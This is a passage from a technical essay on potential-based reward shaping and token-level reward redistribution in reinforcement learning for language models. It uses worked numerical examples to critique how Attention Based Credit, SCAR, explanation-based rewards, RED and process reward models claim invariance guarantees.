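Training with a KL penalty maximises the expected outcome reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model π₀. The optimal policy is then usually spread over many responses:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(R(y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to 1. If every response gains the same constant C, the factor exp(C/β) appears in both the numerator and Z(x) and cancels. Exact shaping, meaning shaping that meets the constant-sum condition, therefore preserves the penalised optimum too.

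Doubling the reward changes the optimal policy when training includes a KL penalty. Bahrpeyma states the converse of the 1999 theorem "up to the standard positive affine transformation of reward", which treats multiplying the reward by a positive number as harmless. That is correct without a penalty, because the best response stays the best. For an example with a penalty, suppose β = 1, two responses have rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference model gives them equal probability. The optimal policy then gives the better response a probability of e/(e + 1), or 0.731. With rewards of 2 and 0, that probability is e²/(e² + 1), or 0.881. Doubling the reward has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β.

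The penalty also makes the constant-sum condition stricter. Dividing the formula for a response y by the formula for a response z gives

π*(y | x) / π*(z | x) = [π₀(y | x) / π₀(z | x)] exp([R(y) − R(z)]/β).

Added rewards multiply this ratio by exp([B(y) − B(z)]/β), which is 1 only if the two sums are equal. Without a penalty, a bonus of 0.1 for bb in the four-response example would leave aa as the best response. With a penalty, any difference between the sums changes the optimum, regardless of the outcome reward, if the reference model gives both responses nonzero probability. At β = 0.05, a common value, a bonus of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by about 7.4.

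*From r to Q* gives the same optimum token by token, as π*(a | s) = exp([Q*(s, a) − V*(s)]/β), where Q* and V* are the optimal values including the penalty. Exact shaping subtracts Φ(s) from both, so their difference stays the same. The paper connects this to a property of logits, the scores that a language model computes for every possible next token and turns into probabilities. Adding the same number to all the logits at a prefix leaves the probabilities unchanged, and this number corresponds to the potential.

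The paper also shows that the optimal policy itself contains a shaped reward:

β log [π*(a | s) / π₀(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s).

In the four-response example with β = 1 and a uniform reference model, V* is 0.601 at the prompt and 0.905 after the token a. The two tokens of aa therefore have log-ratios of 0.304 and 0.095, which sum to 0.399, or 0.601 less than the outcome reward of 1.0. The log-ratios of every other response also sum to 0.601 less than its outcome reward, so they form a dense reward that meets the constant-sum condition. This holds for the optimal policy, whereas the log-ratios of a model not trained to the optimum correspond to whatever reward that model would be optimal for.

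### What a change of reward can preserve

The 1999 theorem concerns the set of optimal policies, but a training run depends on more than which policies are optimal. If the reward of bb in the example rises from 0 to 0.9, the best response is still aa, so the optimal policy is the same. But suppose a small network can represent only two policies, one that always writes ab and one that writes aa and bb equally often. Before the change, the first earns 0.8 and the second earns 0.5 on average. After the change, the second earns 0.95, so training should now produce the second policy instead of the first.

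Exact shaping changes the objective only by a constant. It therefore preserves the ranking of all policies, including those that a given network can represent, and leaves the objective's gradient unchanged.

An algorithm estimates the gradient from a limited number of sampled responses, so two estimators with the same expected value can still produce different updates on every batch. The table shows these distinctions for training with plain gradient steps and no KL penalty.

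| Change | Best response | Ranking of policies | Expected gradient | Update from one batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise bb from 0 to 0.9 | Same | Different | Different | Different |
| Double all rewards | Same | Same | Doubled | Doubled |
| Exact shaping, each token weighted by reward-to-go | Same | Same | Same | Different |
| Exact shaping, GRPO with one total per response | Same | Same | Same | Same |

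### Exact shaping as a baseline

Let G be the reward-to-go from a prefix s without shaping. With γ = 1 and a terminal potential of zero, the shaping rewards from s to the end of the response sum to −Φ(s). The shaped reward-to-go is therefore

G′ = G − Φ(s).

The subtracted potential depends on the prefix but not on the next token, so it is a baseline. If the algorithm instead weights tokens by the return of the whole response, the subtracted potential is Φ(prompt) at every token, and the intermediate potentials have no effect. If all terminal states share a nonzero potential, both weights gain the same constant.

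Suppose the model in the example has written a and is equally likely to choose a or b as the second token. The derivative of log π with respect to the logit of a is 0.5 if the model samples a and −0.5 if it samples b. The update is this derivative times the weight. The four rows correspond to subtracting nothing, the potential of 0.7, the true value of 0.9, and a badly chosen potential of 5.

| Φ after first token a | Update if the model samples a | Update if it samples b | Average | Distance of each update from the average |
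|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 5 | −2.00 | 2.10 | 0.05 | 2.05 |

The average is the same in every row. A potential near the true value removes most of the noise, while a potential of 5 makes it more than four times as large as without shaping.

The true value is not always the best baseline. Han and Hu (2026) recall in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that the lowest-variance single baseline for a prompt is an average of the rewards weighted by the squared size of each response's gradient. This equals the mean reward, which is the prompt's true value, only if reward and squared gradient size are uncorrelated. In language models, longer responses tend to have larger gradients, and length often correlates with reward, so the mean may be far from the best baseline.

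Han and Hu add that the baseline for one response may depend on the other responses to the same prompt. For individual tokens, Φ(s) may likewise depend on everything before the current token, but not on that token or later ones. The guarantee therefore does not cover a reward that depends on later tokens.

The same reasoning applies to a potential that changes during training. Zhang and colleagues advise freezing their length model because the usual guarantee does not directly cover a potential that changes with the policy. This is more cautious than necessary for an algorithm that samples fresh responses for each update. The expected gradient of a batch is correct if Φ stays fixed within the batch and was not fitted to it beforehand, so Φ can change between batches. A changing potential can still disrupt a critic trained with the old one.

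### Exact shaping as an addition to the critic in PPO

In PPO, shaping also acts on the critic's errors. Let V′ be the critic in a run with shaping. Its temporal-difference error is

δ′ₜ = rₜ + γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) + γV′(sₜ₊₁) − V′(sₜ).

Collecting the terms for each state gives

δ′ₜ = rₜ + γ[V′(sₜ₊₁) + Φ(sₜ₊₁)] − [V′(sₜ) + Φ(sₜ)].

The temporal-difference error of a shaped run with critic V′ equals that of an unshaped run with critic V′ + Φ. Both the critic and the potential are taken as zero at the end of the response, so the errors also match at the last step. Generalised advantage estimation adds up these errors with fixed weights, so the two runs compute the same advantages for every value of λ. PPO's clipped objective depends on the reward only through the advantages, so the policy updates are also identical.

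The critics also learn in the same way. With shaping, the critic's target is G − Φ(s), and its error is V′(s) − [G − Φ(s)]. Without shaping, the critic V′ + Φ has the target G and the error [V′(s) + Φ(s)] − G, which is the same number. A developer can therefore get the same effect by leaving the reward unchanged and adding Φ to the critic's output. This is the PPO counterpart of Wiewiora's result that shaping in Q-learning is equivalent to a choice of initial values. A shaped run differs from an ordinary one in that its critic starts with Φ included and has to learn only the remainder.

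How much this matters depends on λ and on how good the critic is. Suppose λ = 0 and the model chooses both tokens of the example with equal probabilities. For the first token, the true values are 0.525 at the prompt, 0.9 after a and 0.15 after b, so the true advantages of a and b are 0.375 and −0.375. A critic that returns zero everywhere gives a and b an advantage of zero, so the first updates contain no information about this choice. With shaping, the same critic gives 0.3 for a and −0.2 for b, which are close to the true advantages. If the potentials of the two prefixes were swapped, the estimates would be −0.2 for a and 0.3 for b, and early training would favour b.

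Once the critic has learned accurate values, the difference disappears. In the shaped run, it then returns 0.125 at the prompt and 0.2 after a, so the advantage of a is 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.125 = 0.375, the correct value. At λ = 1, the critic's errors cause no bias, so a good potential only reduces noise.

Li and colleagues trained with PPO and report that shaping made training converge faster and more stably. The equivalence may explain this, because their critic has to learn from a similarity score that arrives only after the last token, and the potential gives it a rough measure of progress from the start. The potential stays fixed because training does not change the CLIP encoders that produce it. Adding the potential to the critic's output instead of shaping the reward should have given the same speed-up.

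### Why exact shaping cancels in response-level GRPO

GRPO normally gives all tokens of a response the same weight. If a program adds up the shaped rewards of each response before normalising them, exact shaping has no effect. Every total in the group changes by the same constant, the group mean changes by that constant too, and the standard deviation stays as it was. For a group that contains each of the four responses once:

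| Response | Outcome reward | Advantage | Total with exact shaping | Advantage | Total with terminal potentials of 0.5 and 0.9 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 1.0 | 1.20 | 0.6 | 1.20 | 1.1 | 0.85 |
| ab | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 1.3 | 1.12 |
| ba | 0.3 | −0.57 | −0.1 | −0.57 | −0.1 | −0.78 |
| bb | 0 | −1.33 | −0.4 | −1.33 | −0.4 | −1.19 |

The cancellation holds on every batch, so exact shaping does not even reduce the noise here. If a supposedly potential-based reward changes the result of such a run by more than rounding errors and hardware differences would, its shaping terms did not sum to a constant.

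Exact shaping has an effect in GRPO only if it gives different weights to tokens of the same response. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) show that when all tokens of a response share one weight, the update is a weighted sum of whole-response gradients. A dense reward must therefore vary the weights within a response to achieve anything that reweighting whole responses cannot.

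One way to vary the weights across tokens is to use the shaped reward-to-go, G − Φ(s), which makes Φ a baseline as before. Another is to give each token only the reward it receives at its own step, including the outcome reward at the last one. This is equivalent to PPO's estimate with λ = 0 and Φ as the entire critic. The shaping rewards no longer telescope, because the algorithm never adds up the later ones, so the update points in the right direction only to the extent that differences in Φ match differences in the policy's true value.

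Singh and colleagues tested a dense reward that estimates those differences directly. They cut each response at five points, sampled up to four continuations from each cut, and used the share that reached a correct answer as the value of the prefix. Each segment's additional credit was the change in this value across the segment. On mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model made an estimated 1.56 times as much progress per update with four continuations per cut as with ordinary GRPO, and its accuracy was 1.5 percentage points higher after the same number of updates.

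But the continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens. The dense reward scored 14.3 points lower when both methods were allowed the same number of generated tokens, and 7.8 points lower at equal training time. The models were small and the responses short, so the gap may differ in larger runs. Still, even a potential close to the true value can take more compute than the improvement in credit assignment justifies.

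Exact shaping can thus help policy-gradient training only by reducing the variance of the update or the errors of a critic. Either effect can change the policy that a finite run produces, so comparing one run with shaping to one without proves little. If the added rewards have any other effect, such as a lasting preference for longer responses that neither the outcome reward nor critic error explains, then one of the theorem's conditions does not hold.

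### Where clipping and whitening break these equalities

Training programs often process rewards or probabilities before computing an update, and this can undo the cancellation even if the potential is correct. Suppose a program clips every shaping reward to the range from −0.5 to 0.5. In the example with zero terminal potentials, responses that start with a receive 0.3 and then −0.5 instead of −0.7, for a total of −0.2. Responses that start with b still receive −0.4 in total, so clipping gives responses that start with a an advantage of 0.2. If ba had an outcome reward of 0.9, it would be better than ab before shaping but worse afterwards, with a total of 0.5 against 0.6. The final shaping reward is especially likely to be clipped because it subtracts the whole remaining potential at once.

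Reward whitening subtracts the mean of all token rewards in a batch from each token's reward, then divides by their standard deviation. If the mean is 0.01, the subtraction lowers the total reward of a 100-token response by 1 point and that of a 500-token response by 5, so the totals now depend on length. Shaping changes the mean and the standard deviation, so it also changes the deduction per token and the size of the outcome reward. If the program applies the KL penalty separately, this rescaling also moves the penalised optimum, as doubling the reward does. Normalisation over the pooled step rewards of a GRPO group can break the constant sum in a similar way.

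When a program caps probability ratios, a baseline's contribution to the gradient no longer averages to zero. Han and Hu explain that many systems generate responses with one program and train with another, and that the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters. The mismatch is larger in systems that train on responses from an older version of the policy. The standard correction multiplies each token's gradient by the ratio of its probability under the trained policy to its probability under the sampling policy. Large ratios make the update noisy, so programs often cap them.

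Suppose the sampling policy gives a and b probabilities of 0.5 each, and the trained policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The ratios are 1.6 and 0.4, and the derivatives of log π with respect to the logit of a are 0.2 and −0.8. Without a cap, the weighted average of the derivatives is 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0, so a baseline has no effect on average. With the ratios capped at 1.2, the average is 0.12 − 0.16 = −0.04. Subtracting a potential of 0.7 then shifts the expected update by 0.028 in favour of a, whatever the reward.

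Han and Hu discuss a remedy called score centering, which subtracts this average, computed over the whole vocabulary, at each prefix. The remaining gradient averages zero, so a potential that acts as a baseline is again harmless on average. Response-level GRPO does not need score centering for exact shaping, because the constant drops out of the advantages before the program applies the ratios. In PPO, the run with shaping and the run with Φ added to the critic have the same advantages before the program clips any ratios, so they remain identical after clipping. They also remain identical if the program whitens advantages instead of rewards.

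## Spreading a response's reward over its tokens

Reward redistribution splits the score of a finished response among its tokens, so that the parts add up to the score. An answer that scores 0.8 might get 0.5 for its decisive word and small amounts for the rest. The method needs no extra labels or separately designed measure of progress. Since 2024, several papers have proposed versions of it for language models and claimed the guarantee of the 1999 theorem. Most of these versions leave the total reward of every response unchanged, but the updates PPO computes from the parts can still favour a worse response.

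### Return equivalence

The theory behind redistribution is older than its use in language models. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) studied tasks in which a reward arrives long after the actions that earned it. They call two decision processes strictly return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every episode has the same total reward in both. The two processes have the same optimal policies because a policy's expected return is an average of episode totals. This holds however badly the redistribution assigns credit.

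The speed of learning does depend on the redistribution. The best redistribution by RUDDER's criterion immediately gives each action its full expected effect on the outcome, so the expected future reward after every action is zero. The expected reward at each step must then equal Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), the change in expected return from one action to the next. In text, this difference is the advantage of each token after the first. In the four-response example, if the model picks both tokens at random, the prefix a has a value of 0.9. The best redistribution then gives aa 0.9 for its first token and 0.1 for its second, and gives ab 0.9 and −0.1.

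RUDDER approximates this with a network that predicts an episode's return. One can estimate each step's contribution by comparing the network's predictions before and after the step, or by applying an attribution method to its prediction for the finished episode. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prefer the comparison, because attribution uses information from later in the episode and can produce rewards with high variance. They report that RUDDER learned exponentially faster than reward shaping on artificial tasks with delayed rewards and raised PPO's scores on Atari games.

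### Attention Based Credit

In *Dense Reward for Free*, Chan and colleagues apply redistribution to RLHF under the name Attention Based Credit. The reward model is a transformer, and each of its layers computes attention weights that determine how much one token's representation draws on those of other tokens. The model computes its score from the last token's representation, so they take the weights that the last layer uses at that position, average them over the layer's attention heads, and rescale them to sum to 1 over the tokens of the response. The method adds almost no computation because the reward model computes these weights anyway.

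If the response has the score r and token t has the weight αₜ, that token earns αₜr. The basic version adds this to the original reward, which still pays r at the end. The version used in most of the experiments mixes the two:

reward at token t = w αₜ r + (1 − w) × (r if the response ends here, otherwise 0),

where w, between 0 and 1, is the share of the score that the method spreads. Suppose a three-token response has a score of 2 and weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. With w = 0.5, the tokens earn 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 from the spread half, and the last token also gets the other half, 1.0. The total is 2.

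Proposition 3.1 of the paper states that a policy that is optimal for the basic version is also optimal for the original reward. The proof has four steps.

1. By the 1999 theorem, an added reward is safe if it is potential-based.
2. Since γ = 1, it is enough to find a Φ that rises by αₜr when the model writes token t.
3. Let Φ(s) be r times the sum of the weights of all response tokens in s.
4. Each new token adds one term to this sum, so Φ rises by αₜr and the theorem applies.

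### Why the weighted score is not a potential

The third step fails because r and the weights are determined only once the response is finished, so the same state can have different values of Φ, and Φ is not a function of the state. In the three-token response, the prefix that ends after the first token has Φ = 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. If the same first token led to a different ending, with a score of 1 and a first weight of 0.6, that prefix would have Φ = 1 × 0.6 = 0.6.

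Chan and colleagues define the finished response as the one the policy would produce from s. This response is unique if the model always picks its most probable token, and they suggest taking expectations if it samples. The fourth step fails under both definitions. With deterministic decoding, Φ rises by αₜr only when the next token is the one the policy would have chosen. Any other token leads to a different ending, with a different score and different weights for all the earlier tokens, so the old terms no longer cancel. The theorem must hold for these other tokens too, because its whole purpose is to compare them with the policy's choice. Taking expectations also fails because a new token changes the expected credit of the tokens before it.

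The terminal potential is also wrong. The weights sum to 1, so Φ ends at r. Since r differs between responses, the added rewards violate the constant-sum condition. The basic version therefore gives every response a total reward of twice its score, which changes the optimal policy only if training includes a KL penalty. Without one, the proposition's conclusion is true, but its proof is invalid.

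The mixed version gives each response a total reward of wr + (1 − w)r = r. Its changes to the original reward sum to zero for every response, so it preserves the optimum with or without a KL penalty. This is true even at w = 1, where Chan and colleagues say that their proposition would not hold. Their caution would make sense if αₜr were a shaping reward, because only shaping would remain at w = 1. Exact shaping alone would give all responses to a prompt the same total, leaving the model nothing to learn. In their sentiment task, however, the average reward rose steadily with w and appeared to peak at w = 1. The model can therefore learn the objective from the attention rewards alone, as expected from return equivalence but not from shaping.

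### Earlier rewards must not depend on later tokens

A preserved total settles which policy is optimal, but PPO does not weight each token by the total. It uses the rewards from that token onward, minus a critic's estimate. Leaving out the earlier rewards is valid only if

E[ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) × (rewards before step t) ] = 0.

This holds when the prefix sₜ determines the earlier rewards, because they then act as a baseline. Under Attention Based Credit, the prefix does not determine them, because choosing a different token at step t changes the final score and the attention weights, and therefore the credit given to earlier tokens.

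The following example uses invented numbers to show what can go wrong. A response is complete except for its last token, which can be A or B, and w = 1.

| Last token | Score of the response | Attention weight of the last token | Credit to the last token | Credit to earlier tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.8 |

A gives the better response, but B earns more credit at the step where the model chooses between them. If the model picks each with probability 0.5, weighting by the total reward changes the logit of A by 0.25 × (1.0 − 0.8) = 0.05 on average, so A becomes more likely. Weighting by reward-to-go changes it by 0.25 × (0.30 − 0.72) = −0.105, so B becomes more likely. The difference of 0.155 comes from the credit that A would have brought to the earlier tokens, which reward-to-go leaves out.

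A perfect critic does not help, because it returns 0.51 before the last token, which gives A an advantage of −0.21 and B an advantage of 0.21. Changing λ does not help either, because the sum in generalised advantage estimation has only one term at the last token. Without a KL penalty, training would continue until the model always wrote B, even though every response still had the correct total reward.

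Mixing in the terminal reward reduces the error. If a share w of the reward is spread over the tokens and the rest is given at the end, the last token's credit is 1 − 0.7w for A and 0.8 − 0.08w for B, so A's last token gets more credit than B's only if w is below about 0.32. At w = 0.8, the credits are 0.44 for A and 0.74 for B.

The error also depends on the reward model's arbitrary zero point. Lowering both scores by 2 points changes the credits to −0.30 for A and −1.08 for B, so the update now favours A. When scores are positive, the update favours B if the ratio of B's weight to A's exceeds the ratio of A's score to B's. For scores of 9.2 for A and 9.0 for B, close to the average in Chan and colleagues' summarisation task, this happens if B's weight is 3% larger than A's.

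Even an equal split among tokens has this problem. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) lists this split, called IRCR, among earlier redistribution methods. Suppose a model can end its response at the tenth token for a score of 1.0, or continue to the twentieth for a score of 0.8. If it stops, the reward-to-go from the tenth token is 0.1. If it continues, the last eleven tokens earn 0.04 each, so the reward-to-go from the tenth token is 0.44. Reward-to-go therefore favours the longer, worse response. With negative scores, it would favour stopping early.

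This bias does not arise in algorithms that weight every token by the response's total reward, such as GRPO with a single total per response or plain policy gradients without reward-to-go. However, redistribution has no effect in these algorithms, because it doesn't change the total. To benefit from redistribution without the bias, a method must make each token's reward depend only on the prompt and the tokens up to that point.

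### Shapley values and explanation scores

In *SCAR*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raise the separate objection that attention weights are never negative, so a harmful phrase in a high-scoring response still receives a positive reward. They replace the weights with Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it. The players here are pieces of the response, which can be single tokens, grammatical phrases or whole sentences. To value a group of pieces, the method blanks out all the others and scores the result with the reward model. A piece's Shapley value is the average change in score from adding it to the pieces already present, over all orders in which the pieces could be added.

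The exact calculation needs a score for every subset, or 2ᴺ scores for N pieces. SCAR keeps N small by dividing longer responses into larger pieces, and approximates the calculation with Owen values, which treat distant groups of pieces as single blocks. The model receives the reward for each piece when it completes that piece. As in Attention Based Credit, a mixing weight determines how much of the score stays at the end of the response.

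Shapley values sum to the score of the complete response if the empty response has the value zero, which SCAR sets by definition. The total is therefore r for every mixing weight, and the paper's theorem that the optimal policies stay the same is correct when γ = 1. The trouble again lies in reward-to-go, because a Shapley value depends on pieces that come later. Suppose a model has written a sentence that scores 0.4 alone and can end with sentence A or sentence B:

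| Final sentence | Score alone | Score of the full response | Shapley value of the final sentence | Shapley value of the first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Suppose the model has written the first sentence and is choosing between A and B for the next. Sentence A is weak alone but completes the first sentence's argument, while B scores well anywhere. If the model chooses A, the Shapley rule credits half of the combined effect to the first sentence. That may be a fair way to divide credit, but it leaves that half out of A's reward-to-go, which is 0.4 against 0.6 for B. Reward-to-go therefore favours B, although A gives the better response.

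*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang et al., 2025) uses two tools for explaining a model's predictions. SHAP estimates Shapley values for individual tokens, while LIME masks tokens at random and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores. Koo and colleagues claim that any such additive method is potential-based, with Φ(s) equal to a constant times the summed contributions of the tokens in s. This repeats the error of Proposition 3.1. The tools compute each contribution from the finished text, so Φ is not a function of the prefix alone. The contributions also sum to roughly the score, so Φ's terminal value varies with the response.

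The proof also concerns a different reward from the one used in training. The training program passes the contributions through a softmax, which turns them into positive weights that sum to 1, and multiplies each weight by the score. The token rewards still add up to the score, but negative contributions become small positive weights. When the score is negative, the most helpful tokens therefore get the largest penalties. If two tokens contribute 1 and −3 to a score of −2, the softmax gives them weights of 0.98 and 0.02, so the helpful token receives −1.96 and the harmful one −0.04. The average scores in these experiments were positive, so this would have affected only unusually poor responses.

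Koo and colleagues tune the mixing weights with Bayesian optimisation. In each of 25 trials, they train with PPO on 80 samples using one set of weights, then use the average reward on held-out prompts to choose the next set. They use the best weights for a full training run. This search can avoid weights that damage performance, but it does not remove the dependence on later tokens.

### Scoring each prefix in turn

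The method of Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, whose first version went by the name R3HF, corresponds to RUDDER's comparison of successive predictions. It runs the reward model on every prefix and gives each token the change in score:

reward at token t = R(prompt and tokens up to t) − R(prompt and tokens before t).

One pass through the reward model is enough to score every prefix, because the representation at each position depends only on that token and earlier ones. The token rewards telescope to R(full response) − R(prompt). R(prompt) is the same for every response to the prompt, so the constant-sum condition holds.

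This is exact shaping, where Φ is the reward model's score for every unfinished prefix and zero for the finished response. The final step's reward is then the outcome reward minus the score of the last unfinished prefix, as in the formula. Like Attention Based Credit, RED can leave a share 1 − w of the score at the end, which multiplies Φ by w and preserves the guarantee. Li and colleagues describe the potential as the prefix score without setting it to zero for the finished response. Adding shaping terms from that potential to the original reward would count the score twice, but their formula replaces the original reward, so the score is counted only once.

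Li and colleagues also make an unnecessary concession when they write that their rewards violate the Markov property because each one depends on the previous state as well as the current one. They appeal to RUDDER's return equivalence to address this. In text, however, the longer prefix contains the shorter one, so the reward is an ordinary function of state and action and the 1999 theorem applies directly.

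In the A/B example, suppose the unfinished response scores 0.6. RED gives the last token a reward of 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B, which keeps their ranking and the gap of 0.2. The reward-to-go at every earlier token is also correct up to a baseline. PPO with RED therefore makes the same updates as ordinary PPO with the prefix score added to its critic.

How much this helps depends on whether the reward model can judge unfinished text. In the thesis proposal *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, Zhang (2025), one of SCAR's authors, objects that partial responses lie outside the reward model's training data, so their scores can be inaccurate. In RED, such errors make the potential less useful but cancel when the token rewards are summed. The objection also applies to SCAR, which uses the reward model to score responses with blanks in them.

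### What the training runs show

The experiments in these papers measure the reward and the judged quality of responses after limited training, and none of them tests invariance. Such a test would need either a task small enough that the optimal policy is known, or a comparison of the average updates computed from whole-response totals with those computed from reward-to-go.

Chan and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, a 6-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, and a 7-billion-parameter model to hold single-turn conversations. Over ten runs on the review task, Attention Based Credit reached ordinary PPO's best average reward in fewer than half the steps. In the conversation task, an automatic judge preferred responses from the model trained with Attention Based Credit 69% of the time.

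Much of the gain in conversation may come simply from giving every token some reward, however it is divided. The average reward during training was 5.78 for ordinary PPO, 6.44 for an equal split among tokens and 6.55 for attention weights. On the reviews, the equal split scored 6.60, below ordinary PPO. It did help on longer reviews, where ordinary PPO often became unstable and all the dense rewards stayed stable, but Chan and colleagues note that they did not tune the settings extensively.

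Chan and colleagues attribute the improvement to a large fall in the critic's loss, which Koo and colleagues also observed. Part of that fall occurs because the critic's targets are smaller. With a terminal reward, the critic has to predict r at every token, whereas with an equal split its target shrinks steadily towards zero over the response, and the average squared target is about r²/3. The loss would therefore drop by about two thirds even if the critic's percentage error stayed the same.

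Later comparisons of Attention Based Credit with ordinary PPO have conflicting results. Scores in the table are comparable only within a row, because each setting uses its own reward model. The scores from Chan and colleagues are averages during training, while the others are averages on test prompts.

| Experiment | Task | Policy model | Ordinary PPO | Attention Based Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
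| Chan and colleagues | Film reviews | GPT-2 | 7.21 | 8.32 |
| Chan and colleagues | Summaries | GPT-J 6B | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Chan and colleagues | Conversation | OpenLLaMA 7B | 5.78 | 6.55 |
| Li and colleagues | Questions | LLaMA 7B | 1.46 | −0.43 |
| Li and colleagues | Questions | LLaMA 3 8B | 3.97 | 2.48 |
| Li and colleagues | Summaries | LLaMA 7B | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Li and colleagues | Summaries | LLaMA 3 8B | 1.88 | 1.68 |
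| Koo and colleagues | Conversation | OpenLLaMA 7B | 5.94 | 6.24 |
| Koo and colleagues | Conversation | Llama 3.2 3B | 4.35 | 4.42 |

Koo and colleagues replicated the result in the setting most like the original, reusing Chan and colleagues' conversation models and data. The result reversed in all four of Li and colleagues' comparisons. Li and colleagues suggest that attention weights fail to capture what the reward model responds to. Bias from later tokens would also explain the reversal, and no experiment separates the two possible causes. Cao and colleagues report that SCAR learned faster and reached a higher final reward than both ordinary RLHF and attention-based credit on sentiment control, summarisation and instruction following.

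RED scored higher than ordinary PPO in all six of Li and colleagues' comparisons on questions and summaries. On questions, LLaMA 7B scored 3.48 with RED and 1.46 with PPO, and LLaMA 3 8B scored 5.63 and 3.97. The advantage was smaller when a judge compared responses directly. On questions with LLaMA 7B, GPT-4 preferred RED's answers in 33% of cases and PPO's in 19.5%, and called the rest ties. RED also moved further from the reference model early in training. Exact shaping does not change the optimal balance between score and KL penalty, so a gap this large between RED and PPO means that at least one of the runs had not converged.

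Li and colleagues tested robustness by adding random noise to each token's reward and subtracting the sum of the noise at the last token. RED still beat the terminal reward when the noise was as large as the natural spread of the token rewards. They take this as evidence that even a poor redistribution can train well. But the noise averages zero whichever token the model chooses next, so it makes the updates less precise without biasing them. In the A/B example, the credits change systematically with the token chosen, and the experiment did not test redistributions of that kind.

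The RED paper also reports results with RLOO, an algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and uses the average score of the others as the baseline for each response. RLOO usually gives a whole response one weight, so RED should change nothing, just as exact shaping changes nothing in response-level GRPO. With RED, however, the score on questions rose from −0.08 to 0.25. In a task that combined helpfulness with safety, the helpfulness score rose from 1.33 to 2.27 and the harmfulness score from 0.85 to 2.05. The paper describes its training procedure in detail only for PPO, so the differences could come from token-level weights or from variation between runs.

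The results for explanation scores depend heavily on tuning. With a fixed share of w = 0.8, SHAP and LIME scored 5.91 and 5.86 in the OpenLLaMA conversation task, slightly below ordinary PPO's 5.94. With tuned weights, a combination of the two reached 6.58, the best result in that task. The tuned versions had an advantage, however, because ordinary PPO had no comparable search over its settings. Adding attention weights as a third source lowered the score to 5.74. A successful search could have matched the earlier score by giving the third source a weight of zero, so Koo and colleagues conclude that 25 trials were probably too few.

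## Process reward models interpreted as potentials

RED took its potential from an ordinary reward model, which was trained to score only finished responses. A process reward model (PRM) is trained to score the intermediate steps of a response, such as the lines of a mathematical solution, so it could supply a better potential. But researchers have trained PRMs to predict four different quantities, and not all of them are potentials or differences of potentials.

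### What a step's score can mean

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) describes a PRM trained to predict whether people labeled each step of a mathematical solution correct or incorrect. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) calls such PRMs correctness-based, and points out that a logically correct step does not necessarily make a correct final answer more likely. For example, copying out the question is a correct step that brings the solution no closer.

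Math-Shepherd, a method by Wang and colleagues, scores solution steps without human labels. It samples several continuations from a step and uses the fraction that reach the right answer as the step's score. The score therefore estimates the value of the prefix ending at that step, which is the chance of success from there.

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) reward each step by how much it changes the chance of a correct final answer. They use the name "process advantage verifiers" for PRMs that predict this change.

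An implicit PRM is a language model that scores each token by the log-ratio β log[π_φ(a | s)/π₀(a | s)], where π_φ is the PRM and π₀ is a reference model. Training it requires labels only for whole responses. Liu and colleagues explain that developers train the log-ratio of the complete response to predict the outcome, which also yields scores for individual steps.

To compare the four, suppose a model solves a problem half the time. One response is correct and has three steps, and the chances of success after each step are 0.6, 0.9 and 1. Another has four sound steps and a mistake in the fifth, with chances of 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0. The last row assumes an ideal implicit PRM with β = 1 and a reference model that also solves the problem half the time.

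| Score of a step | Relation to a potential | Sum for the correct response | Sum for the wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the step is correct, otherwise 0 | Neither a value nor a change in value | 3 | 4 |
| Chance of success after the step | A potential | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Change in the chance of success | A difference of potentials | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Log-ratio of two models | Outcome reward plus a difference of potentials | 0.38 | −0.62 |

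Adding correctness scores to the outcome reward changes the objective, because their potential ends at a different value for each response. The earlier bonus of 0.1 per sound step has the same flaw.

A value-based score is a potential, so a training program should reward the change in that score at each step. If the program adds up the scores themselves, a response gets more reward for having more steps, and in the example the wrong response gets the higher total reward.

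The value of a finished response is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so the changes in value sum to the outcome minus 0.5, the chance of success at the prompt. Because this sum already includes the outcome, the changes can replace the outcome reward. Adding them to the outcome reward instead counts the outcome twice, which is harmless without a KL penalty.

However, a learned PRM may misjudge the finished response. If it gives the incorrect response a final value of 0.9, the changes in value sum to 0.4 instead of −0.5. Keeping the checked outcome as the reward and setting the potential to zero at the end fixes this, because the PRM's errors then cancel, as they do in RED.

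### The policy's own value as the potential

Let V^π be the value function of the current policy π, which is zero once the response has ended. Each action a leads to exactly one next prefix s′, so

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + V^π(s′).

With Φ = V^π and γ = 1, the shaped reward is therefore

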